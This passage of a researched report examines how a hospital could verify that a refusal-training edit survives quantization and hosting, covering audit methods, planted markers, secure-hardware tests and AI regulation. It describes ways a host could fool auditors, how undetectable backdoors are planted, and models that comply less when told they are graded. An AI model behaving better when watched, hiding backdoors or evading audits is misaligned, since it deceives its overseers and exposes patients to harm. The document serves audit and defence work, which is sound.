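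In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test detected quantized or watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 Llama services from nine hosts in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed significantly from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's services failed every test, and one was about as far from Meta's model as GPT-3.5 was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Gao's coauthor Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test, though the paper states that no host saw the results before publication.

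### Honest hosts differ too

A significant difference doesn't prove that a host swapped the model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) had models always pick the most likely token to remove deliberate randomness. Over 100 queries, the hosts' answers still never exactly matched those of local copies. Hosts use different processors and software. They also choose their own temperature (how much randomness to allow), repetition penalties and default instructions, often without documenting them.

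Allowing for all of this variation keeps an auditor from accusing honest hosts, but it may also hide a real substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how much this allowance reduces detection. Its test runs each answer through a copy of the advertised model and calculates the answer's surprisal, which is higher the less likely the copy was to produce it. Harmless settings tend to raise or lower the surprisal of all the answers together, so the test first adjusts the copy's temperature to cancel the shared shift. It then counts the answers whose surprisal is still more than three standard deviations too high. The auditor flags the host if this count is higher than any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would normally produce.

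On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The researchers also built mixtures in which a different model wrote 10% of the answers. These are some of the detection rates with 200 requests:

| Advertised model | Model that wrote 10% of the answers | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous Qwen release, from another host | 33% | 69% |
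| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous Qwen release, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | A cheaper Gemma model | 89% | 100% |

Gao and colleagues' test, adapted to allow for the same configurations, detected none of the main 10% mixtures it was tried on. The previous Qwen release is the substitute most relevant to the hospital's case, because W0 is also an earlier version of the model the hospital expects. With long answers, the detection rate for that release fell from 69% to zero when a different company served it.

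*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested services that pass requests on to other hosts. Its audit flagged a different base model 78% of the time and a slightly different temperature 8% of the time. But it flagged the right model 61% of the time when only the reasoning-length setting had changed.

Some substitutions are much cruder. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers of closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and found that 187 research papers had used 17 of them. They tested 24 services from three resellers. Eleven failed a check that compares a model's answers with those of known models, and three more deviated substantially. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Some resellers' models scored lower for harmfulness than the official ones, and others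 scored nearly twice as high.

### Watching one host for changes

Auditors can detect much smaller changes by comparing a host's current outputs with its earlier ones. Some hosts return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that repeatedly sends the letter "x", requests one token, and compares the average log probabilities with earlier ones. The test can detect a single step of full fine-tuning. Running it hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

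Small adapter edits were harder to detect with every method tested, but the adapters were trained for at most 512 steps at a very low learning rate, so a real safety edit would probably be easier to detect. Over four months of monitoring 189 services revealed 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two hosts replied that they could not share details, and two others did not reply. The method also requires hosts to return the probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable services on the gateway OpenRouter did.

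In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model using only its output text. They look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the model's first token then varies between the two, but a tiny change to the weights can break the tie so that the same token appears every time. Three samples from an unchanged model would also all show the same token a quarter of the time, so the team combines five such prompts.

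The test's performance is measured by AUC, the chance that it ranks a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. At $2.20 a year, the test scored 0.90, and the next-best text-only method scored 0.61. Over 23 days, the test found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes: the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

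These methods would probably detect a switch from W1 to W0 if C made it for all requests. But if C had been running W0 from the start, there would be no change to detect. A software update can also trigger an alert, so the hospital would still have to find out what had changed.

### Recomputing the host's answers

The hospital could avoid much of the statistical noise if it could repeat C's random choices. A model gives every possible next token a score, ℓ. Common server software adds random noise, g, multiplied by the temperature, T, and picks the token with the highest total:

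z = ℓ + T × g

The computer generates the noise from a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the same seed and software can regenerate it. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, feed the host's answer through a trusted copy of the model, add the same noise and work out which token should have the highest total at each position. If the host gave a different token, they measure how far its total falls below the highest. A shortfall of 0.01 is probably due to rounding, but one of 4 probably isn't. With honest hosts, over 98% of tokens match exactly.

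These are the AUC scores for a Qwen model with 30 billion weights:

| Change by the host | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights quantized to 4 bits | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Model's working memory stored in 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature raised from 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.528 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

If the auditor accepts at most 1% false alarms, the score for 4-bit weights falls to 0.79 at 100 tokens but is still 1.000 at 1,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues tested quantization, wrong settings and simulated bugs, but not a missing fine-tuning edit. On a request that Q refuses and W0 answers, the first few tokens would probably show a large shortfall. On other subjects the two models might be hard to tell apart.

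C would have to accept a seed with each request and disclose how its software picks tokens. The hospital would need a copy of Q, because checking against W1 would flag the quantization that B had declared. Without the seed, the hospital could measure how improbable the answers are under Q on average, but detecting changes such as quantization would take five to ten times as many samples. C could also defeat this test by adjusting the temperature until the average matched the expected value.

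At temperature zero, sampling adds no randomness, so the tester doesn't need a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the unquantized model, and Silicon Flow's resembled those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest host could pass this test by running the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

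In another version, the host sends a compressed record of the model's internal activity with each answer. This can detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens. But C could generate an answer with W0, then run the text through Q to produce a matching record. The extra computation would deter a host trying to save money, but perhaps not one that wanted fewer refusals.

With seeds, the hospital can check real conversations. It could save every conversation and later replay the ones that mentioned self-harm. C would have to choose which model to use before knowing which answers anyone would check.

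### How many questions to ask

A missing safety edit may noticeably change very few answers. Let p be the fraction of prompts on which W0 and W1 differ in a way that matters. The chance that n random prompts include none of these is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of including at least one, this must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Share of prompts the edit affects | Prompts for a 95% chance of including one |
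|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 50% | 5 |

If the edit affects one patient message in a thousand, the hospital needs to send about 3,000 ordinary messages to be fairly sure of including an affected one. Gao and colleagues' 25 prompts would have a 2.5% chance of including one, and 200 requests would have an 18% chance. Sending 3,000 requests would cost under $2.40 at the prices in *API-TAIL*, but someone would have to find what might be a single wrong answer among the responses.

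Fine-tuning can also slightly change answers on unrelated subjects. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on computer code, their test detected the change more than half the time using prompts from Wikipedia. But they compared models under identical conditions. An auditor who allows for differences between honest hosts could easily miss an edit this small.

Testing the edited behaviour directly is far more efficient. In A's hypothetical provenance statement, W1 refused 968 of 1,000 test requests and W0 refused 412. Suppose the hospital sends C 20 similar requests and requires at least 16 refusals. A model with W1's refusal rate would fail about 0.03% of the time, and one with W0's would pass about 0.05% of the time. Detecting partial damage takes more requests, around 150 to tell a refusal rate of 97% from one of 90% with a 5% chance of error either way.

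### If the host recognises the test

A host could easily spot twenty blunt questions about self-harm. Cai and colleagues describe how a host could compare incoming prompts with known test questions, send matches to the genuine model and send everything else to a cheaper one. C could even pass the hospital's test by running W0 behind a filter that refused the test questions.

Research on substitution mostly assumes the host wants to save money. W0 and W1 cost the same to run, so C would need another motive, such as customer complaints about refusals. C could then use Q for nearly every request and switch to a model made from W0 only for requests that Q would refuse. A general identity test would get Q's answers almost every time.

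If C recognised questions about self-harm by their subject and sent them all to the edited model, patients would get the edited model too, so the trick would do them little harm. The hospital should worry more about C recognising the auditor. C could recognise a test from an unfamiliar account, wording from a public benchmark, a burst of similar questions, a temperature of zero or a request for a single token. The hospital should therefore write new questions in the style of patients' messages and send them through its normal service, a few at a time, for as long as it uses C.

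### Planted markers

A marker is a harmless hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model so they can check for it later. *vTune* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues) describes markers for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model and want to know whether it used their data. The customer copies a few training examples, adds an unusual trigger phrase to the end of each copied prompt and puts a signature phrase at the start of each answer. A model trained on these examples should produce the signature when a prompt contains the trigger, while other models almost certainly won't.

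In most of the experiments, about 0.5% of the training examples contained the marker. The trained models usually gave the signature in over 90% of tests, although one model trained on Japanese news summaries did so in only 36%. The pass mark was 10%, and about ten queries were enough to check it. A company's estimated chance of passing by guessing the signature was below 1 in 10³³. Markers added about 1% to the training work and had little effect on the models' other abilities. They also worked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the customer never sees the weights.

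This is strong evidence that the model learned the marker, but weaker evidence that the company used all the data. Zhang and colleagues calculate that with 50 marked examples among 10,000, a company would have to train on about half the data to have an even chance of including half the marked ones. But they found that five marked examples could be enough for a model to learn the marker fully. A random tenth of the data would include at least five about 57% of the time, so a company that skipped 90% of the data might well pass.

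A could adapt the idea by planting a marker in its refusal training and privately telling the hospital the trigger and signature. If C then ran W0, or subtracted A's adapter from W1, the marker should disappear along with the refusals. But C would see the trigger the first time the hospital used it and could program its server to return the signature from then on, so the hospital would need a supply of unused triggers. A would also have to declare the markers to the regulator, because they are technically backdoors.

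The marker might also survive changes that weaken or remove the refusals. Abliteration may not remove anything that a signature phrase with an unrelated trigger depends on, and harmless fine-tuning could weaken the refusals without affecting the marker. Zhang and colleagues did not test either case. Until someone does, the hospital should treat a working marker as evidence that A's training took place, and test the refusals separately.

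A could tie the two more closely by training the model to use a distinctive phrase in the refusals themselves, so that the phrase would disappear if the refusals did. C could still imitate it with a hidden instruction telling W0 to refuse in those words, but patients would then get the refusals too, at least while C kept the instruction in place.

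## Testing that the edit works and that nothing else was added

Suppose every file matches: W1 is W0 plus A's adapter, B made Q from W1, and C's server runs Q. The hospital still doesn't know whether Q refuses requests for methods of self-harm, or whether it also does something nobody declared.

### Comparing answers before and after

To test the edit, A or a laboratory sends the same requests to W0 and W1, with the same settings, and counts the refusals. The test should also include harmless requests that sound alarming, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

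Giving both versions the same requests lets the tester see which answers changed and in which direction. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared small chat models with their quantized copies this way. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45% of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are messages written to get around a model's refusals, while a 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The two versions differed on 67 prompts, with only the original complying on 54 and only the copy on 13. If quantization had changed answers at random, the split would have been about even. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it was more cautious in general rather than better at recognising harm.

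A tester can learn little from a different answer to a single request. Kaya also made 8-bit copies, which barely differ from the originals. In a test that forced each reply to begin with a few words of compliance, the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of requests, although overall rates of harmful answers did not differ significantly. A tester should therefore compare rates, and include a nearly identical copy to see how much the answers vary anyway.

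The scoring method can matter as much as the requests. In the same test, an AI judge found harmful content in 21% of one model's replies, while the figure from Kaya's own labels was 38%. Much of the gap came from replies that had begun to comply but were cut off at the length limit. A's provenance statement already contains the hashes of the tested file and the test requests. It should also identify the scoring program, the chat template and settings such as the length limit, because someone who changed these could get a different score from the same weights.

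### Why Q needs its own test

A's score for W1 would be more useful to the hospital if quantization left refusals alone whenever it left general quality alone. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this on 51 combinations of model and number format. In ten of them, a standard quality score fell by no more than about two points, or even rose, while the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 points. These are five of the ten:

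| Model | Quantization | Change in quality score | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 points | −68 points |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −23 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ, 4-bit | −1.5 | −16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12 |

A hospital that checked only a model's medical knowledge could also miss a drop in how often it refuses harmful requests. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) quantized Qwen2.5 7B to 4 bits with GPTQ in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*. The model's scores on three sets of medical questions fell by less than 2%, but it refused 18% fewer harmful medical requests.

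Kaya's experiments suggest why the results vary so much. When Kaya shuffled the rounding errors among the weights, their effect on refusals averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the effect. Refusals therefore depend on exactly how each weight was rounded, so two files with the same number of bits per weight can behave differently.

Q uses llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format, which has a fairly good record. It had no significant effect on refusals in the two models Kaya tried it on, and none of Kadadekar's six Q4_K_M files changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points, although one failed the wider safety checks. But these results cover only the models' ordinary refusals. A's edit is a small, late addition, and *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* showed that quantization can almost completely undo an edit of that kind, so Q itself has to be tested.

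### Running the test in secure hardware

If A runs the safety test, the hospital has to trust A's score. An outside auditor would be more credible, but A might not want to hand over its secret weights, and the auditor might not want to reveal questions that A could train on.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test in a trusted execution environment so that neither side has to show the other anything:

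1. The protected area starts up and produces a hardware report of the software it is running.
2. A sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and scoring program.
3. The software inside decrypts and hashes all of these, runs the test and calculates a single result.
4. The chip signs a record that links the result to the hashes, and the system publishes it in a transparency log.

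A host can then run the same model in another protected area and send each user a signed record linking the answer to the model and its test result. This would connect the safety score to the service patients use.

The design can also quantize a model inside the protected area and sign a record linking the quantized copy to the full model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a company could then deploy the full model and treat the quantized copy's result as a valid approximation. Kadadekar's and Kaya's results are a good reason not to do this, so the auditor should test whichever file the host will run.

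The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's servers, with 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Without a graphics processor, it produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an ordinary set-up with one. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the ordinary set-up's $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of an ordinary processor without the protected area. Schnabl and colleagues think that graphics processors with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

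Even the slow version would be practical for a refusal test. If each answer to A's 1,000 requests had 100 tokens, the test would take about 15 hours and cost around $6. The hospital would still have to trust the chip, even if the test ran on A's premises.

### Proving a score without trusting a chip

A could instead prove its score with a zero-knowledge proof. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that proves that a model with a particular weight hash produced a particular output. A language model needs a separate proof for each token. For a toy model with 250,000 weights, one proof took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes. At that rate, proving a 100-token answer would take over three days, although several machines could share the work.

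*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves most of this effort by scoring a prepared text instead of having the model write one. Scoring the whole text takes one pass through the model. A commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so A can't tailor the model to them. The auditor might choose a dangerous request followed by a refusal, and A would then prove the probability the model assigns to that refusal.

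For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimate that each proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor could check a proof in under half a second. The researchers added up separate measurements of the main operations, using artificial data, so a complete proof could take longer. If each of A's 1,000 requests needed its own proof, producing them all for a model with 13 billion weights would take about 36 hours.

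The result is weaker evidence than a test of answers the model actually generates. A model might assign a fairly high probability to the auditor's refusal and still be more likely to comply. The auditor could measure the probability of a compliant answer and compare the two, but the model might comply in different words. Like the proofs of training, the result covers a whole-number copy of the weights rather than the released file.

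### If the model behaves better in tests

A signed result can still mislead the hospital if the model refuses more often in tests than in conversations with patients. The same weights produce both behaviours, so neither a hash nor a proof would reveal the difference.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open-weight models the same 200 harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0% of the requests on average, but with only 13.2% when the introduction said that a grader would assess the reply. A test with that introduction would miss more than a quarter of the harmful answers. These figures come from an AI judge, and a simple keyword search found a difference of only half a percentage point.

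However, compliance fell even further, to 12.2%, when the introduction said that the situation was real. These models may therefore have become more cautious in response to any hint that the answer mattered, rather than to the test as such.

Nayan and colleagues also asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use. The best model had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans in earlier research. Training to follow instructions improved this ability more than model size did. A safety edit is also extra training, so it might make a model better at both recognising tests and refusing. Part of W1's improvement over W0 would then disappear in real use. The study did not test this.

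The problem may be growing in the most capable models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, says the model mentions being tested significantly more often than its predecessors. According to *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, a critical blog post about that system card, Anthropic also found signals inside Claude Opus 4.6 associated with being tested. When the company suppressed them, the model misbehaved more, particularly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it.

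An auditor with the weights could do the same with W1 by suppressing any such signals and repeating the refusal test. A large fall in refusals would suggest that the published score was too favorable, although the suppression might have damaged the refusals. Without the weights, the auditor can only make the test as much like ordinary use as possible.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

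Undeclared behaviour is harder to test for than refusals, and an attacker can make the search practically hopeless.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly wants to sell applicants a way to get any loan approved.

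One of their two methods uses a digital signature. The company adds a small circuit to the model, which treats part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as its signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the model's answer. Only someone with the company's private key can produce a valid signature, so the bank could test the model for years without triggering the backdoor. The method works on any classifier and requires only that secure signatures are possible, the same assumption behind every signing tool. It doesn't hide the circuit, so someone who inspected the weights might notice it, but they couldn't trigger it without the key.

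The other method hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one layer of units between input and output. For an application x, written as a list of numbers, each unit computes

cos(2π(g · x + b)),

where g and b are random numbers chosen before training. Training only decides how much each unit counts towards the answer. The company chooses g so that adding a secret key to any application increases g · x by about one half. Because cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every unit then changes sign, and so does the model's answer. To tell these values of g from truly random ones, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

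In this method the company trains the model on the right data and cheats only when it chooses the random numbers. If the bank repeated the training with the company's random numbers, it would reproduce the backdoor exactly. Training an adapter usually starts from random numbers too, so a regulator that plans to repeat A's training should supply the numbers before A starts, or generate them jointly with A.

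These proofs show that an attacker can build some undetectable backdoors, not that every backdoor is undetectable. The proof against a tester with full access covers networks with one layer of random units, while a language model has many layers, all of them trained. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept. They expect statistical tests to catch many cruder backdoors, such as those an attacker creates by adding poisoned training examples.

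Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues found that most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive it. Any search should cover Q as well as W1, because an attacker can prepare weights that misbehave only after quantization.

### Comparing the models' internal activity

An inspector with the weights can also look for undeclared changes inside the model. They run the same inputs through W0 and W1, record each layer's outputs, and subtract one set from the other. A's edit should cause large differences on requests about self-harm and small ones on questions about cooking. A large difference on cooking would be worth investigating.

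*Silent Alarm* (2026) describes a more detailed comparison that shows which kinds of dangerous situation a change affects, in which direction and in which layers. Its protocol compares models at different levels of quantization, but could in principle also compare W0 with W1. An inspector who already knows what kind of change to look for could also use the tool that Goel and colleagues trained to describe a model's edits.

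So far, internal differences seem to be poor predictors of behaviour. Kadadekar measured how closely the refusal direction, which abliteration removes, matched the original's in each of 11 quantized models, on a scale where 1 means identical. Every model scored above 0.97, including one whose refusal rate had fallen by 68 points, so an inspector relying on this score would have missed that failure. Kaya found that quantization shifted activity along the refusal direction in the models whose refusals changed, but also in copies whose refusals did not, so treating such a shift as a sign of failure would raise false alarms.

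Kadadekar had more success with a screen that checks how a model words its refusals. Models that refused less often tended to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways. The screen flagged all ten quantized files whose refusals had dropped while quality held up. It also flagged 12 of the other 35, though some of those 12 may have had other faults. Kadadekar designed and tested the screen on the same files, so it could do worse on new ones. It also depends on a visible drop in refusals, which a dormant backdoor would not cause.

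Comparing the models' activity can miss a backdoor if none of the inspector's inputs contains the trigger, because the activity may then differ very little.

### What a scanner's result means

Backdoor scanners automate the search. Some look for a short piece of text that makes a model misbehave in many different contexts, and others look for a group of training examples that produce unusual internal activity.

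Whether an alarm means much depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a scan of 100,000 models gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 models with a backdoor | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 clean models | 1,998 | 97,902 |

Only about 4% of flagged models have a backdoor, so the hospital should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate rather than as proof. A clean result reduces the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000.

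Even that reassurance holds only if the 90% applies to the backdoor in question. Researchers have to measure detection rates on backdoors they planted or already know about. Someone with a copy of the scanner can keep adjusting a backdoor until the scanner misses it. For the networks in Goldwasser and colleagues' second method, no efficient scanner can do noticeably better than guessing.

### The base model

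Exact matching doesn't have this weakness, because it detects changes however well they are hidden. If Q matches a rebuild from W1, and W1 matches W0 plus the adapter, nobody has changed the weights outside the declared steps. If an attacker had added the signature circuit after A published W0, the comparison would fail, unless the circuit was part of the declared adapter.

The remaining risk depends on where someone hid the behaviour:

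| Hiding place | What an inspector can do |
|---|---|
| Q, during quantization | Exclude it with an exact rebuild from W1 |
| W1, outside the declared adapter | Exclude it by merging the adapter into W0 again |
| The adapter | Make it much harder by reading the training examples and repeating the training |
| W0 | Search for it, without being able to exclude it |

W0 has no earlier version to compare it with. Repeating its training would take about as much computing power as the original run, along with data that developers rarely release in full. Even if the repeated run reproduced W0 exactly, that would not show what was in the data, which is far too large for anyone to read, or how the developer chose the random numbers.

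A can narrow the problem by starting from a base model that many independent researchers have studied. Casper and colleagues note that open weights make such research possible, citing the safety studies that followed the release of DeepSeek's R1 model. They also warn that a long supply chain gives more people a chance to insert a backdoor. Exact matching removes most of the later chances, so researchers can concentrate on one file. Their findings then apply to every model built on that file, as long as each developer can use the file's hash to show that it started from it.

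An older base also limits what an attacker could have targeted. If A published W0 before the hospital planned its service, nobody could have designed a backdoor in W0 for that service. An attacker could still have planted a general one, such as a secret phrase that switches off all refusals.

Years of public study should reassure the hospital more about some backdoors than others. Millions of users might stumble on a trigger that is an ordinary phrase, but never on one that is a valid signature. A popular base is also a more valuable target for attackers. In this example A made both the base and the edit, so even if every file matches and Q passes every test, the hospital still has to trust that A hid nothing in W0.

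## What regulators can require and inspect

A regulator could order most of the checks described so far. The main rules for developers of large AI models are the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. None of them requires anyone to show that a promised edit is in the model people are using, although a regulator could build on some of their provisions.

### The EU AI Act

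The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", usually the company that developed the model and put it on the market. Providers must keep technical documentation, though free and open-source models are exempt unless they are among the most powerful. Companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few whose models pose "systemic risk".

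The Code's documentation form has an entry for evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a hash, where available. A hash of W1 would identify A's file, but it wouldn't show that the file contains the refusal training or that C runs that file.

Signatories with the most powerful models also agree to protect their weights against theft and unauthorised access. This commitment ends when they publish the weights, so it doesn't cover copies that B or C might alter. It also doesn't apply if a more capable model is already available for download.

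Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could therefore ask A for W1 and check the edit, but A doesn't have to volunteer the evidence.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The changes include later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office is now the sole supervisor of a system whose provider also developed the underlying model. The hospital's chat service uses another organisation's model, so supervision could be split between the AI Office and a national authority.

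### When a modifier becomes a provider

The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025) that, under the Commission's guidelines, later training by the original provider never creates a new model. W0 and W1 are therefore the same model under the Act, even though only one has the edit.

Companies that modify another company's model become providers only in exceptional cases. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at modifications that use more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Orrick notes that even then, these companies' duties cover only the modification.

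Almost no safety edit or reversion comes near this threshold. Suppose A trained W0 on 15 trillion tokens. For a given model, the compute needed for full training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so another firm would have to fine-tune W0 on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. A's 12,000 refusal examples, at 2,048 tokens each, total about 25 million tokens, which is 200,000 times fewer than 5 trillion.

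Removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 hours of processor time. At a constant 10^15 operations per second, that would be about 8 × 10^21 operations. The law firm Freshfields explains that a modifier who can't estimate the computing power used for the original model should use fixed thresholds: a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. The removal would have used about a quarter of the lower threshold.

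Freshfields describes the underlying test as whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing every refusal might well change the risk, so the Commission could argue that computing power is the wrong measure here, although its own FAQ makes that harder to argue.

### California, New York and Illinois

All three state laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and most duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, which is below the threshold. A's model is probably below it too. B and C didn't train a model, so the laws don't apply to them.

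A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same wording. This requirement is the laws' main safeguard against tampering, and it doesn't cover what happens to weights after release.

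Developers must also publish a report before deploying a "substantially modified" version of a covered model. Their own frameworks describe how they decide which changes are substantial. A developer that considers a refusal edit too small to report could also consider its removal too small to report.

All three laws ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. A developer that announced it had removed knowledge of biological weapons and then served the old weights could be breaking the law. The ban excludes statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that served the wrong file by mistake might be exempt. The ban probably wouldn't cover a false promise that a model will refuse self-harm requests, because the laws define catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes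 over $1 billion in damage. General consumer protection law might still apply.

Tampering with weights is a reportable incident in its own right only if it causes death or injury. California allows 15 days to report an incident, and the other two states allow 72 hours.

| Law | Takes effect | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2026 | Not required |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | Not required |
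| Illinois | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Every year from 2028 |

The California date comes from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's governor signed the current version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Illinois law, which the governor signed on 6 July, is the first in the country to require outside audits, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes.

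In Illinois, an auditor checks whether a developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and reporting duties. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Developers must follow their own frameworks, so a developer that promised in its framework to publish the hash of every deployed model would be legally bound to do so, and the auditor could check whether it did. Breaking the promise could bring a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

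Regulators might also be able to ask for hashes directly. New York and Illinois make large developers file a disclosure statement containing any information the responsible agency requires. The statement mainly covers ownership and contact details, so a developer might challenge a demand for technical data. New York's regulator also has broad power to make rules. Illinois requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format to help people verify claims about models, and a hash would fit well in those summaries.

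### What an auditor could check now

Illinois won't require audits until 2028, but an auditor with access to a large developer's systems could already run several checks. They could hash the weights that the safety team tested and compare the result with hashes of the weights on randomly chosen servers. If the developer quantized the model in between, the auditor could ask it to repeat the conversion and compare the output with the deployed file. An exact match may not be possible for methods that run on graphics processors, so the auditor should also run the safety tests on the deployed file. They could also inspect the adapters, hidden instructions and filters on the server, and repeat some of the tests through an ordinary customer account.

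An auditor who visits once a year learns little about the rest of the year. If the company entered every deployment in a transparency log as it happened, the auditor could pick past dates and ask for the matching server records. The auditor still couldn't rule out a backdoor in the base model, and the company could mislead them by falsifying its records unless the servers also used secure hardware.

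### A government test of one version

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how narrow even a careful government test can be. CAISI published it on 8 July, about three weeks after Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released the model. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran an 8-bit version on its own cloud servers, because Z.ai seemed to use that version for its customers.

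GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten longer tasks that involved developing a working attack on software.

CAISI didn't test Z.ai's own service or any other host's, and warned that results there could differ, especially for safeguards. It also didn't test any version of the model with its safeguards removed. The hospital therefore can't learn from the assessment what would happen if C served a 4-bit copy or an abliterated one.

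CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores, one in science and one in mathematics. This was a sensible check for configuration errors, but Kadadekar's results suggest it was weak evidence that quantization did not change the model's refusals.

CAISI also didn't publish a hash of the files or say which revision it downloaded. If Z.ai later replaced the files under the same name, a reader couldn't tell which ones CAISI had tested. A hash would take one line and reveal nothing sensitive, since anyone could already download the weights.

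### Medical devices and voting machines

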